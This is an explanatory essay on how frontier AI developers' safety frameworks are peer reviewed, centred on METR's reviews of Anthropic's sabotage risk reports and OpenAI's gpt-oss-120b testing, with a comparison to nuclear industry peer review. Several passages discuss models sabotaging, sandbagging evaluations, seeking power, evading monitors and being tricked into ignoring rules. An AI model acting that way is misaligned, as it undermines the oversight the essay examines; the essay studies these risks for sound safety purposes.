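# Peer review of frontier AI developers' safety frameworks: learning or certification

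## What is being reviewed, and for what purpose

A safety framework is a published policy that sets out how an AI developer will identify, assess and limit severe risks from the frontier models it trains, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These risks are mostly catastrophic, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Each developer chooses its own name for the document. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. In a peer review, people who do comparable work at another developer or a specialist outside body examine the document or the practice behind it and report what they find.

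A developer may want a peer review of its safety framework to find mistakes while it can still fix them. Customers, governments and rival developers want to know how far they can rely on what the developer says. A review that helps the developer may do little for these outsiders, and readers easily mistake helpful comments for proof that a model is safe. Much of the confusion comes from uncertainty about what the reviewer examined.

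### What a framework contains

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks and identifies nine recurring elements. Most of the frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make severe harm markedly more likely if a model acquired them, such as the ability to give significant help to people with an undergraduate science degree who want to make and use a biological weapon.

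The developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, to find out whether the model has crossed a threshold. Seven of the twelve developers also commit to drawing out the model's full ability, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer must put safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights, its learned numbers, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Others limit what users can get out of the model, through filters, monitoring and restricted access. The remaining parts cover governance, meaning who decides, who checks the decision, and how the developer may change the policy.

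OpenAI's framework shows how these parts connect. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system that reaches "High" capability in a tracked field such as cybersecurity must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. This is called an "if-then commitment" because reaching the capability triggers the requirement for safeguards. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, but OpenAI was still applying the existing rules on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new security holes in many well-defended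 systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. The strength of the required safeguards therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "sufficiently", and OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an internal advisory group that may review such decisions and a board committee that may oversee them.

Frameworks differ more over when to stop. METR found that nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development; those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no conditions for halting development. Developers also rewrite these clauses. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version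 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the commitment to delay depends on what competitors are doing. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the commitment ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

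Frameworks spread quickly after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish one as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. By December 2025 twelve developers had published, while METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, still gave the number as twelve when it was revised in March 2026, and added that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. Since then frameworks have grown more in length than in number, partly because laws in California and the European Union now refer to them. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit that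 grades developers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks but judges that these have "weak teeth".

### The text, the conduct and the risk report

A reviewer can examine the text of a framework, the developer's compliance with it, or a risk report written under it. Each requires different evidence, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others.

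Reviewers need only the public document to assess a framework's text. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and the totals ranged from 8% to 34%. They acknowledge how little these scores cover. They checked whether a commitment was present, so a developer could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything. They also could not tell whether developers kept their commitments. They give the example of xAI, which had committed to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them.

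A developer's safety practices can also go beyond its published framework. By late September 2026, OpenAI wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), but it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". A reviewer who read only the published Preparedness Framework that month would have missed these practices.

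The choice of what to review can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The watchdog project AI Lab Watch, which also considers conduct outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, where Meta's text was more detailed, and regard the assessments as complementary. That seems right, but a reader who saw only the two rankings could not know it.

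Reviews of the text also age quickly. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored was out of date before their revised study appeared.

Compliance is harder to check from outside. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that almost nobody except the people who implement a framework knows whether the company follows it. Those who don't know include customers, governments, the company's own board and many of its employees. To find out, a reviewer needs internal reports, interviews with staff and perhaps access to technical systems. Anthropic commits to commissioning such a review from a third party about once a year, and limits its scope to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

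In a risk report, a developer argues, under its framework, how large a given risk from its models is at a given date. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months, covering its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The company presents evidence about what the models can do, describes the safeguards in place, estimates the remaining risk, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. An outside reviewer, as METR has been for some of Anthropic's reports, assesses whether the report contains enough information to judge the risk and whether its reasoning is sound. The reviewer also identifies points of disagreement and ways to reduce the risk further. These conclusions apply to particular models at a particular time, so a much more capable model can make them obsolete even if the framework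 has not changed.

### Following the rules and having good ones

A compliance review checks whether a developer follows its framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low. Homewood and colleagues also count the way the developer implements the framework as part of adequacy, but they still distinguish adequacy from compliance.

A hypothetical case shows how a framework's adequacy differs from a developer's compliance with it. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model on questions about handling dangerous pathogens, and to switch on strict filters if the model gets more than 80% of them right. A new model gets 70%. The developer has run the test on schedule, filed the result and obtained the right signature, and it leaves the filters off. A compliance reviewer finds nothing wrong. A biologist who reads the same framework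 objects that models scoring 60% already help novices past the hardest steps, so the threshold is too high and the framework is inadequate. The developer accepts this and lowers the threshold to 50%, which satisfies the biologist. Some months later, management brings a launch forward and the team releases the next model without running the test, breaching a framework that is now adequate.

Real compliance findings can be much smaller than that. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. An outsider can learn almost nothing from the three-day delay about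 whether testing every three months was often enough. The missing techniques matter more, because weak testing can hide a capability that the thresholds are meant to catch.

Anthropic dealt with the deadline by extending the interval between tests to six months, on the ground that rushed testing is worse testing. That may well be true, but a compliance reviewer working from the new text would pass a developer that tests half as often, and only an adequacy reviewer could ask whether the longer interval is safe. Compliance is also easy for a developer that promises little. In most of the frameworks they read, Stelling and colleagues found significant actions, including pausing development, qualified by phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make a commitment hard to breach.

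### Improvement or judgement

The terms "formative" and "summative", which describe a review's purpose, come from the study of school curricula. *Evaluation in Instructional Design* (Johnson and Dick, 2012) describes how reformers in the United States spent millions of dollars on new textbooks and teaching methods, which evaluators then compared with traditional courses. Many pupils had learned very little from the new material. Critics, including the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach and the philosopher Michael Scriven, recognized that someone should have found the problems sooner. Cronbach argued in 1963 that evaluation contributes more while a course can still be changed than when it appraises a finished one. Scriven disputed that ranking, and in 1967 he named the first use formative evaluation and the second summative evaluation.

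In *Die Methodologie der Evaluation*, the German translation of his 1967 essay, Scriven separates the goals of evaluation from its roles, and treats "formative" and "summative" as roles. The goal is much the same in both roles, to find out how good something is. He describes formative evaluation as evaluating outcomes at an intermediate stage of development, when the people building the thing can use the result to improve it. In the summative role, the result goes to someone who has to make a judgement about the finished product, such as whether to buy it. Applied to safety frameworks, a formative review is meant to help the developer improve, and a summative review is meant to produce a judgement that others will use, such as a grade, a pass or a ranking.

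One document can serve both learning and certification, because the difference lies in how it is used. Stelling and colleagues give a score, the reasons for it and suggestions for improvement for each of 780 pairings of developer and criterion. Staff at Cohere could use their company's entries as a to-do list, and a journalist could use the same results to report that Cohere came last. Anthropic has both uses in mind for the external reviews it plans for its risk reports. It wants recommendations for reducing risk, and it also wants the reviewers' judgements to "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public". A reviewer who settles on a purpose in advance can shape how the findings are worded and circulated, but cannot fully control what readers do with them.

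### What to call it, and who counts as a peer

A review is an examination that ends in findings, and it may be quite informal. An audit follows a more formal or standardised procedure, often to check that a company meets a legal duty. Assurance is the degree of justified confidence that either gives its readers, and audits typically give more. Homewood and colleagues chose the word "review" because they had in mind voluntary checks against a policy that the company has written for itself.

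Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that something meets a stated standard. Homewood and colleagues mention that Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. A customer can reasonably rely on it as evidence of how the company manages information security, but not of whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Risk reports have no comparable certification yet. Anthropic writes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the external reviews it has in mind, and it calls its own attempt an experiment.

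A peer here is anyone who does comparable work. This includes staff of another developer, who write and apply a framework of their own, specialist evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research, and academics who study the same risks. Homewood and colleagues also suggest accounting, consulting and law firms as possible compliance reviewers. These firms may be very good at checking records against a procedure, but calling them peers would stretch the word. A peer is also not necessarily independent. A third-party review, in the strict sense, comes from a body that is independent of the developer and does not compete with it, so a rival's staff cannot provide one, however well they know the work.

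Specialist outside bodies have written most of the published reviews so far, and competing developers have written hardly any. The scored assessments that Stelling and colleagues list come from AI Lab Watch, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI itself. Unscored comparisons have come from METR, the British government's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of developers. The Forum's comparison is the closest of these to review by competitors, and it described what frameworks have in common without grading any of them.

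## How comments from a reviewer improve a developer's work

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, which it defined as the risk that a model acts harmfully on its own and so contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and asked METR to comment publicly on the argument. METR commented while the report was still a draft, so Anthropic could also use the comments to improve it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the two organisations worked, from the start of the official review on 20 August to publication on 28 October.

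### From first draft to publication

A few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts. On 20 August Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft and showed them which passages it planned to remove from the public version. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, but at first could not discuss the material with the rest of METR. Anthropic soon added a draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team and sample data from earlier tests. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. METR therefore did not have to rediscover weaknesses that Anthropic's own reviewers had already found.

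METR's task was to assess evidence that Anthropic had mostly gathered itself. The essay *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* argues that this plausibly takes very different skills from producing new evidence, and that well-known papers on AI auditing conflate the two. A reviewer in METR's position depends on what the developer shares and has to keep asking for more.

After reading the draft and Anthropic's first written answers, METR asked for details on five subjects. Anthropic supplied evidence on how accurately its automated monitors spot bad behaviour, and on a troubling pattern in early versions of Opus 4. METR considered testing the monitors with its own collection of recorded misbehaviour but, after talking to Anthropic's researchers, decided that the examples were too unlike the behaviour the monitors look for. When METR asked how much more computation had gone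 into Opus 4 than into earlier models, Anthropic shared a little at first and more later, though METR could not check the estimates directly. Anthropic also said it had received no whistleblower reports that it was breaking its policy on sabotage risks.

METR's question about training led to a correction. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that text to check on them. The text is less reliable for this if the developer has trained the model to make it look acceptable. Anthropic had told METR that it had done a negligible amount of this training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in another model's system card, a document that developers issue alongside a release.

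Anthropic's staff found their own mistake after METR asked what lay behind an answer. The correction did not make the report more convincing, since METR's published review cites the training pressure as a reason to doubt one of Anthropic's main claims. But it may have affected practice somewhat. METR had proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind, and it called the steps Anthropic then suggested for future models promising.

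### The assurance checklist

Anthropic's mistaken answer about training came from an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR needed to make but could not test from outside. METR first used one in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

METR asked Anthropic whether it could confirm a set of assumptions, and why. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Another was that METR's access to the model was good enough to get performance close to the best Anthropic had seen. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that it was not withholding anything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be.

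A developer can leave an awkward fact out of a report without writing anything false. Leaving it out is harder when a reviewer asks about it directly, especially if employees who know the truth can read the answer. For this reason, METR asked Anthropic to let its staff read its answers. METR also planned structured interviews with employees who had not seen the answers, to compare their accounts with Anthropic's. Anthropic openly asked for volunteers with relevant knowledge and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately.

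When METR published, it had interviewed one Anthropic employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between what that employee believed and what Anthropic had written. This is weak evidence, because a single employee is unlikely to know a model's training, testing and monitoring equally well. Having employees read the written answers also interferes with interviewing them, because those who have read the answers will have them in mind when METR interviews them.

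METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so outsiders know little beyond the questions. METR describes only one answer in any detail, the one about training pressure, which was wrong at first. The checklist was useful there because METR followed up on the answer with more questions.

### How METR graded the report, and what changed

METR broke Anthropic's case into 16 claims and rated each on two dimensions. "Adequacy of information" covers whether the evidence is clear, or whether Anthropic could easily have settled an ambiguity by sharing more. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic expresses the right degree of confidence in it. Each dimension has three possible ratings:

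- "Sufficient" means that METR found no issues, or only minor ones that were unlikely to affect the key conclusion.
- "Non-critical" means that METR found at least one significant issue but did not believe it significantly affected the key conclusion.
- "Critical" means that METR found an issue severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the key conclusion.

METR recorded separately whether it agreed with each claim. It agreed with 14, mostly agreed with two, and rated nothing "Critical". It rated Anthropic's main conclusion about Opus 4 "Non-critical" on both dimensions, which signals a significant problem, but still agreed with it. This can help an author learn that an argument is weak even when the reviewer thinks the answer is right. The label "Non-critical" was a poor choice because it sounds like a clean result. METR changed it to "Significant issue(s)" in its next review.

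Anthropic had cited how easily users can trick Opus 4 into ignoring its rules as a sign that the model was not very competent. In its detailed comments beneath these ratings, METR replied that this was barely evidence of competence either way. METR also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence mattered most, so that readers could tell which result, if wrong, would overturn the conclusion. A more serious comment was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the harmful actions involved in several of the nine routes by which it thought sabotage could lead to catastrophe. METR thought the risk estimate might depend on this, because current models might be able to carry out such actions if Anthropic took no precautions.

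An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, so the total fell from 23 to 12. Because some of the 12 were new, METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original issues. METR writes that Anthropic's published report addresses many of the earlier issues but does not say which ones, so it is hard to tell why each was dropped. Anthropic may have run a new analysis, softened a claim or explained what it had meant.

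METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some of the redacted material on the differences between models. The final report states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more computation it had used to train Opus 4. The published review covers the version that Anthropic shared on 26 October. Anthropic read the review before release, as its confidentiality agreement with METR required, and made no changes.

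The review made Anthropic's account of the risk more accurate and easier to criticise. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, and both models were already in use, so there is much less evidence that the review made the models themselves safer.

### A second round in three weeks

METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February, and METR asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. A day later METR submitted its finished work to Anthropic for publication review.

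METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* has two versions, one for each draft of Anthropic's report. METR published both and recommends the earlier one, which covers the draft METR originally received. After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two of its eight significant issues and six of its 15 minor ones, and listed the ones it removed. For example, Anthropic had argued that its training methods were unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, but had considered mainly the risk from reinforcement learning. METR objected that other stages of training could also give a model such goals. In the later version, METR dropped the objection, raised the claim's rating for rigour to "Sufficient", and changed its verdict from "Mostly agree" to "Agree".

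METR also marked issues that it had dropped or downgraded because of information Anthropic shared privately. For example, Anthropic had run an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR at first found the information about the scan seriously incomplete. Anthropic then told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

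In another exchange, Anthropic admitted that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A formative review needs this kind of candour, but the reviewer's slight loss of confidence would have given a developer that cared mainly about the verdict a reason to say less.

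After the revision, METR still had two main disagreements with Anthropic. It thought that Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals were too weak, and that Anthropic had given too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. For the latter, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

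METR recommended better ways of finding the upper limits of models' abilities in its October 2025 review, and four months later it made much the same complaint. Anthropic had stated in the 2025 report that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. The Opus 4.6 report left out this assumption, and the March version still omitted it after METR asked Anthropic to restore it. Anthropic could rewrite an argument within a week of receiving the comments, but new experiments take longer, and a developer without a running list of earlier comments can undo improvements it has already made.

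Anthropic had more power over publication this time, including a general right to veto the review. It did not use the veto, but METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

### A reply to every recommendation

OpenAI kept a clearer record of its responses when METR reviewed its tests of gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Anyone can download and modify this open-weight model, so OpenAI had trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity to see whether an attacker could push it to the "High" level in its framework. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major developers could have run these experiments themselves. OpenAI therefore asked outside experts to criticise its methods and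 recommend improvements.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. OpenAI told METR which ones it had adopted, gave reasons for rejecting the others, and reported publicly that it had incorporated nine. METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR counted one urgent request as only partly met. Some of the changes were practical. For example, METR had asked for more checks on a test of whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

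OpenAI partly met METR's request for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as "High". It first replied that it makes the decision through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could improve how OpenAI measured the model without learning what result would have counted as dangerous.

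OpenAI had restricted the review to recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. Ruling out harder recommendations at the start naturally raises the share that a developer adopts.

### Releasing early and revising often

These exchanges fit the approach Holden Karnofsky recommends in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). He argues that AI companies should develop their safety policies much as they develop their products, by releasing an early version, noticing what is wrong with it and improving it continually.

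He starts from the premise that risk management in older industries works because people know fairly well what they are looking for. Nuclear regulators can estimate the probability of specific accidents that would damage a reactor's core. Drug regulators rely on studies that measure a medicine's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. But someone assessing how far AI could help people make biological weapons has to ask which steps a model could assist with, for which weapons and for whom, and how to recognise a model capable of it. The concern is mostly about models that do not exist yet, so there are no past incidents to count.

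Karnofsky thinks that it could take decades to answer such questions rigorously. He doubts that AI development will stop for that long, but he also rejects letting it continue without restrictions. He therefore argues that companies should adopt rough commitments now and expect to replace them. He accepts that these commitments will often be poorly explained and justified. He suggests that critics might do more good by looking at how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list the important open questions and eventually resolve them, than by attacking the lack of rigour.

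The frequency of revision is a poor measure of learning, because counting versions treats every loosened rule as progress. One of Anthropic's many revisions weakened its original commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse changes made in version 3.0, and it complains that newer frameworks in general sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's findings as a retreat, although a company may have good reasons for loosening a rule.

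Karnofsky's suggestion about open questions holds up better. METR's second request for OpenAI's thresholds shows how it can work, because anyone can now check whether OpenAI has answered. Anyone can also check whether Anthropic has answered METR's requests, made in 2025 and again in 2026, for upper limits on ability. A critic needs to know what the reviewer asked, what the developer changed and whether the change dealt with the problem.

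A more serious difficulty is that some harms cannot be undone. A software company can repair a faulty product after users report problems, but if a model helps someone start an epidemic, improving the developer's framework afterwards will not bring back the people who died. Karnofsky partly concedes this, writing that it may be impossible to get well-founded answers until clearly dangerous systems exist, "at which point the risks may be significant".

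Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants developers to meet a much higher standard. In The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*, he asks for proof that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, which he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that outside evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. If a company may carry on until an evaluator finds a danger, slow or inconclusive research benefits the company.

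Karnofsky could reply that nobody knows how to produce the proof Russell wants, so demanding it amounts to demanding a halt. Even if that is true, it does not follow that a developer can safely learn by trial and error. Testing is supposed to reveal dangers before release, but it has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings.

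METR's review of Opus 4.6 shows how much a reviewer may rely on experience after release. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been publicly available for weeks without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it wasn't available when Anthropic released the model. If a model's first serious failure might be catastrophic, its developer would most need such evidence at release.

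Karnofsky's approach works well for improving documents, tests and safeguards while the models are still fairly safe. But before an irreversible step, the developer has to finish the revisions. OpenAI came close to doing this with gpt-oss-120b. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and OpenAI collected its reviewers' advice before the release. However, METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and the limit of 14 business days left little room for a reviewer to find a problem that would take months to solve.

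### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

METR's reviews are unusually detailed, so they are a poor guide to how developers normally respond to outsiders. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, covers a much larger sample of 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identifies 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

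Most of these findings did not call for a response from a particular company. The researchers kept 211 that reported an adverse test result for an identifiable model or developer and that might be a credible hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a "specific and proportionate" response to each one. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

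The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments and other policymakers did not do much better, as 40 of the 211 findings had influenced policy, only one of them through binding action.

The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on, because the study counts a company as not having responded if it fixed a problem quietly or announced a fix without crediting the outsider. Companies may have reasons to stay silent, since describing a new safeguard can help people get around it. Poor reporting is also common. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about what they did. In the study behind the 86% figure, researchers at the Belfer Center conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that others can attribute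 and verify.

The 25 findings with a documented response need similar care. A company may credit an outside evaluator for a safeguard it was already planning, perhaps to look responsive. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) raised this problem with the voluntary commitments that seven companies made at the White House in 2023. Companies reported more testing a year later, but Rishi Bommasani of Stanford said it was unclear whether they would have done it without the commitments.

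Even when a developer's action closely matches a reviewer's earlier recommendation, the recommendation may not have caused it. In its review of the February draft on Opus 4.6, METR recommended that Anthropic deliberately attack its own monitoring systems to find their weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that in March a METR employee spent three weeks doing this for some of Anthropic's systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The recommendation may have led to the project, but the two came so close together that it is at least as likely that METR and Anthropic had already planned it.

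METR's reviews of Anthropic would probably add little to the Belfer Center's count. Most of METR's comments criticise reasoning rather than report new test results, and Anthropic mostly responded by revising a document. The correction about training pressure was valuable, but a corrected paragraph is not a mitigation as the Belfer Center's researchers use the term. Their study is better evidence about whether companies visibly repair dangerous models than about whether reviewers help them think more clearly.

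The best evidence that a comment caused a change would be a dated record of the developer's plans before it received the comment, and of what it did afterwards and why. METR's paired reviews of Opus 4.6 come close to this for the text of a report, since Anthropic revised the report within a week of receiving the draft review. Changes in practice are harder to follow because they may take months. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish which recommendations they intend to adopt, set out a plan for doing so and report periodically on their progress. They also propose making a senior employee formally accountable for the response. A developer could still present an old plan as a response to new advice, but outsiders could see which recommendations it had not carried out.

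## Review among competitors, in nuclear power, chemicals and AI

METR tests frontier models but does not train them, so its staff know parts of a developer's work only from the outside. The people outside the company who know that work best are employed by its rivals. An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities at one company can often see that a rival's test is too weak, because she has made the same mistake herself. She can also copy whatever the rival does better, which gives her employer a reason to lend her as a reviewer.

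Reactor engineers already help their competitors in this way. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how a reactor operator at River Bend, a plant run by the American utility Entergy, contacted Ed McVey, a manager at Entergy's competitor Exelon whom he had met at a technical committee. McVey's superiors supported his decision to spend a week at River Bend, and the plant used his suggestions very successfully over the following year.

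Competitors also have reasons to review badly. A reviewer might exaggerate faults to hurt a rival, or play them down because the rival will review her company next. A developer that shows a rival how it gets the best performance out of a model during a safety test may also be showing it how to build a better product. Even if both companies agree that something is wrong, antitrust law may limit what they can do about it. It often restricts the penalties companies can impose on one another for breaking a collective agreement, as the management researchers King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

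American nuclear operators have kept up peer review for more than 45 years despite these difficulties. American chemical companies set up a looser programme, and researchers have been able to measure its effects much better.

### How nuclear operators review one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By April the American utilities had formed a committee of eight senior executives to direct the industry's response, according to the National Academies. According to Claims Journal (2010), a commission appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set up a body to promote high standards. Later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

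INPO describes its methods in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 for review by other governments. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. Their dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million, and their chief executives hold most of its board seats. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry offers the board a different view.

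The industry also supplies many of the reviewers. INPO has about 305 permanent employees, and people on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months make up about a third of its technical staff. INPO expected another 650 people from the industry to join it for short assignments in 2025. They bring recent experience of running a plant, and they see how other plants handle problems they will face again at their own.

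INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, alternating full peer reviews with visits whose size depends on the plant's performance. The team analyses the plant's data before it arrives. On site, it observes the work, talks to staff and compares what it finds with INPO's performance objectives and criteria, which cover 15 areas. INPO writes these standards with the industry and often sets them above legal requirements. It makes no allowance for a particular utility's constraints, such as union agreements.

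At the end of the visit, the team briefs the utility's chief executive. The briefing covers the plant's safety culture, meaning how far its leaders and staff put safety before everything else. The utility then gets a written report with areas for improvement and a single number rating the plant's overall performance. INPO later checks that the utility has made the corrections.

The report stays confidential. Members may not pass it outside their own organisations, and INPO expects them not to use its information for competitive advantage. They are also supposed to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff would not speak frankly if outsiders could misuse what they said.

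A weak plant still faces pressure when its results are confidential. INPO holds an annual conference for chief executives, and attendance is 100%, according to slides published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. King and Lenox point out that revealing a company's poor performance relative to others is embarrassing even in a closed meeting of chief executives. The other executives have good reason to care, because an accident at one plant would damage the whole industry.

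INPO watches plants with poor results more closely, and those in its lowest group need a recovery plan, with help from INPO and other utilities. If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive can raise the matter with the utility's chief executive and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. Members that belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, have told INPO to send the insurer copies of their evaluation reports, and the results affect their premiums. Devanney, a blogger who thinks far more highly of INPO than of the regulator, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

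This system is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inspects plants for compliance with federal rules and can shut them down. When INPO finds something that a utility must report to the regulator, it first tells the utility's managers so they can report it themselves. If they fail to report a breach of the rules, INPO makes sure the regulator knows. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to reveal its own assessment of a plant to the regulator by the time they wrote, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

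An INPO review is therefore formative for plant staff, who get advice, and also summative for the chief executive and the insurer, who get a rating as well. The public sees neither the advice nor the rating, so people who live near a reactor have to rely on the regulator's inspections for assurance and may never learn that INPO rated the plant poorly.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) applies much the same method internationally. The industry formed it after the 1986 Chernobyl accident to share good practice and lessons from experience, according to Jeff Place of INPO (*Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, American Nuclear Society, 2026). INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres, and that centre's members include operators in Canada, China, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The two bodies overlap so much in the United States that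 a full review of an American plant is officially a WANO peer review.

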